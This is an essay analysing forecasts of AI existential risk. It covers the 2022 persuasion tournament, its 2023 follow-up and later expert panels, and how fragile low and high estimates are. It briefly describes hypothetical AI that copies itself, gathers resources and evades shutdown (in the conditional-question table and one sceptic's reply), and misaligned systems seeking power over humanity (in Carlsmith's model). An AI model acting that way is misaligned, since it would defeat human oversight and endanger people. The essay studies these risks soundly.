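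### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The best-known low estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records of short-term prediction, and 89 experts on AI and other dangers.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median AI expert said 3% and 12%. A superforecaster who gave the median extinction estimate, but would have said 20% if one blocking condition failed, was therefore about 98% sure that the condition would hold. The medians don't show whether the superforecasters relied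 on one condition or many.

Rosenberg and colleagues ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagreed so much. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks the two groups read, argued online and held moderated calls in which each side had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Both sides could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

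The sceptics' median forecast gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, so they were not counting on a capability plateau. But they expected the changes after that to be slow. Some thought a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, or that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the worried group. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being.

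So the 0.12% estimate depends largely on the date. A sceptic who thinks existential catastrophe would be 20% likely if AI became the dominant force this century would have to be 99.4% sure that AI won't become dominant by then to reach 0.12%.

The narrow definition also lowers the estimate. The median sceptic's figure was about ten times higher, at 1%, for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, because many sceptics thought it would be extremely hard to kill the last survivors. Gradual disempowerment that left people alive and reasonably prosperous would not count.

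### What would have changed their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked 37 questions about how the estimates would change if certain things happened, in all but one case by 2030. The table gives medians for five of them.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of it | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Worried: chance of it | Worried: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
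| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

None of the events raised the median sceptic's estimate above about 1.5%. This is some evidence that the sceptics' low estimates did not depend on one condition whose failure would raise them to 20%. But each event is only a partial sign that such a condition has failed, and nobody asked the sceptics how their estimates would change if several events happened together.

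Sceptics could not have expected much bigger changes without contradicting themselves, because a person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of it ever reaching 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance of it ever reaching 20%.

AI has since solved novel mathematical problems, at least in the ordinary sense of the words. The sceptics had thought this more likely than the worried group did, and by their own account it should hardly change their risk estimate.

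### How the forecasts have fared

The tournament's superforecasters badly underestimated the speed of AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* averages the forecasts for this outcome and for the results on three tests of AI ability. Superforecasters had given the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

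Such mistakes were not new. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which forecasters underestimated progress on two AI benchmarks. They underestimated it again in a follow-up contest, although they already knew about the first surprise.

This does not show that the tournament's pessimists are right about catastrophe. Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy was not clearly related to how dangerous participants thought AI was. The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035, ten years too late. That error hardly matters to a forecast for 2100 based on the difficulty of killing everyone, but it matters a good deal more to one based on AI developing slowly.

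Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, and this happened in less than a year.

Panel members have changed their views, though not dramatically. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares their answers from mid-2025 and the following spring. On a ten-level scale of how important AI will be by 2040, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The median forecast in both groups is now an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. People who hold that view can't get a very low risk estimate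 from a plateau alone, because a 20% chance of a plateau only limits the risk to 80%.

The panel's next survey came close to measuring how much risk estimates depend on slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The estimate was 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and AI is only a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. If those were the only two possibilities, an expert with these two figures and an overall estimate of 4% would be 75% sure of slow progress.

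The experts therefore think slow progress would cut the risk by four-fifths, to 2%, but not eliminate it. Some risk may remain because AI that is still an assistant in 2030 could become much more powerful by 2060.

### Sceptics who give no probability

Many prominent sceptics, including Narayanan and Kapoor, never give a numerical risk estimate, so readers cannot infer from one how sure they are that the blocking condition will hold. A reader who uses Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis to justify an estimate of 0.4% has to supply the missing figures. If the reader thinks a sudden jump in AI's abilities, the exception Narayanan now allows for, would raise the risk to 20%, the reader would have to be 98% sure that no such jump will happen, which Narayanan and Kapoor have not claimed.

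The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, states flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. He may be right, but his claim covers only two companies. Basing a very low risk estimate on it would also require ruling out other developers and methods that nobody has tried yet. The same is true of Marcus's and LeCun's arguments about the limits of language models. Misuse and war would need separate arguments, since neither requires superintelligence.

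Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". He doubts that AI will soon automate AI research, quickly become far more capable than any human, and transform the world shortly afterwards. One reason is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and changes of that size almost never happen. But he accepts that AI is improving rapidly, and thinks none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is decisive. At most, he writes, they show that believers are wrong about the speed and scale of change, and the strongest of them do not dispute its direction.

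An argument about speed supports a delay, so it is hard to use one to justify 98% confidence in a lasting block. A delay lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 more than the probability that one ever happens. Williams makes these points without giving his own estimate, but he concludes that sceptics must accept that the believers might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

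### Whether a low estimate is fragile

An estimate that depends on one condition can change a great deal after one surprise. Suppose the woman who is 98% sure of a stall sees evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is not going to stall as if it is. Her odds of no stall go from 1:49 to 10:49, which is a 17% chance, and her estimate of catastrophe rises more than eightfold, from 0.4% to 3.4%. The same evidence would less than double the estimate of someone who had thought a stall only 50% likely, raising it from 10% to about 18%.

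The Olympiad result surprised the superforecasters by about this much. People who give 2% to things that happen may also be too sure of their blocking conditions. If one in ten such conditions failed, instead of one in fifty, the woman's 0.4% should have been 2%. Four results on related tests are a small sample for judging calibration, but all four forecasts were wrong in the direction that would make risk estimates like hers too low.

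She could first reply that she has many modest doubts rather than one strong one. If three independent conditions each have a 73% chance of holding, she can also be 98% confident that at least one holds. If she then became certain that one of them fails, her risk estimate would rise only to about 1.5%.

Some sceptics' low estimates of AI risk seem to depend largely on one condition. In 2023, superforecasters put probabilities on the six conditions in Carlsmith's model of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. They gave 80% to dangerous AI being feasible by 2070, 90% to strong incentives to build it, and 58% to alignment being hard. They gave 25% to misaligned systems seeking power in a seriously harmful way, 5% to this going as far as disempowering humanity, and 40% to that being an existential catastrophe. The product is 0.2%, although they put the overall risk at 1%. Most of these doubts are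 moderate, and the 5% accounts for much of why the product is so low. If it were 40%, Carlsmith's own figure, the product would be 1.7%.

Separate doubts can also share a source. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics were somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption supports the beliefs that robots will lag, that firms will take decades to adopt AI and that governments will have time to react. Evidence against it would weaken all three.

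She could also reply that one reason is enough if the evidence for it is strong. Physicists are certain that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine, almost entirely because of the laws of thermodynamics. They would lose that certainty if those laws turned out to be wrong, but this doesn't justify giving the machine a 5% chance. No known law of nature would stop AI below a dangerous level, and slow adoption is a historical pattern with exceptions, so neither condition supports that kind of certainty.

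The best reply for many sceptics is that catastrophe would be unlikely even if their main condition failed. Someone whose risk estimate would rise only from 0.4% to 1% if the condition failed needs to be just 60% sure that it holds. One sceptic in the follow-up, asked about AI that could copy itself and evade shutdown, replied that it might be only barely able to do so, that it might have no reason to harm anyone, and that people would respond with stronger safeguards. The panel's experts likewise thought that even with rapid progress there was a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe on the scale they were asked about. A sceptic who gives this reply should be ready to explain what would protect people if the main condition failed, since most of the disagreement is now about that.

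### High estimates that depend on nothing going right

A very high estimate needs a similar kind of confidence that no blocking condition will hold. Suppose any one of the five candidates (a plateau, slow adoption, an agreement, chip control or a well-meaning leader) would be enough to prevent catastrophe, and that they are independent and equally likely. Anyone who puts the risk of catastrophe above 90% must then be at least 97.9% sure that each of them will fail. They can be less sure if the conditions tend to fail together, or if most of them would leave some route open anyway.

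Soares, who posts as So8res, puts the risk of AI catastrophe at more than 90%. He attributes the remaining chance of survival to three possibilities: he may be wrong about humanity's competence, his whole model may be "way off-base for some reason", or humanity may, with a "teeny chance", get every step right. Together, these must account for less than 10%. If the risk would be 20% were his model wrong, he can give at most a 12.5% probability to its being wrong, even if catastrophe is certain when it is right.

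He doesn't expect a shock to make humanity competent enough to change his mind. After the 2012 American election, he saw pressure building among voters and hoped it would push politics in a direction he liked. He writes that he was right about the pressure, but the 2016 election was not what he had hoped for.

Other worried people have changed their estimates more readily. Six of the 11 in the follow-up lowered theirs within two months, and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, including one who went from 60% to 30%. In proportional terms, the high estimates were about as sensitive to hypothetical developments as the low ones. A theoretical solution to alignment would have lowered the group's median from 25% to 2%, a factor of about twelve. The sceptics' median would have risen from 0.1% to 1.3%, a factor of thirteen,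 if AI had killed growing numbers of people twice.

For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The sceptics' median estimate would rise to 1% if the typical superforecaster's estimate reached 5%. The worried group's median would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, halved their estimates. Relying on well-informed colleagues is reasonable, but it makes eleven similar estimates from one side weaker evidence than eleven reached independently.
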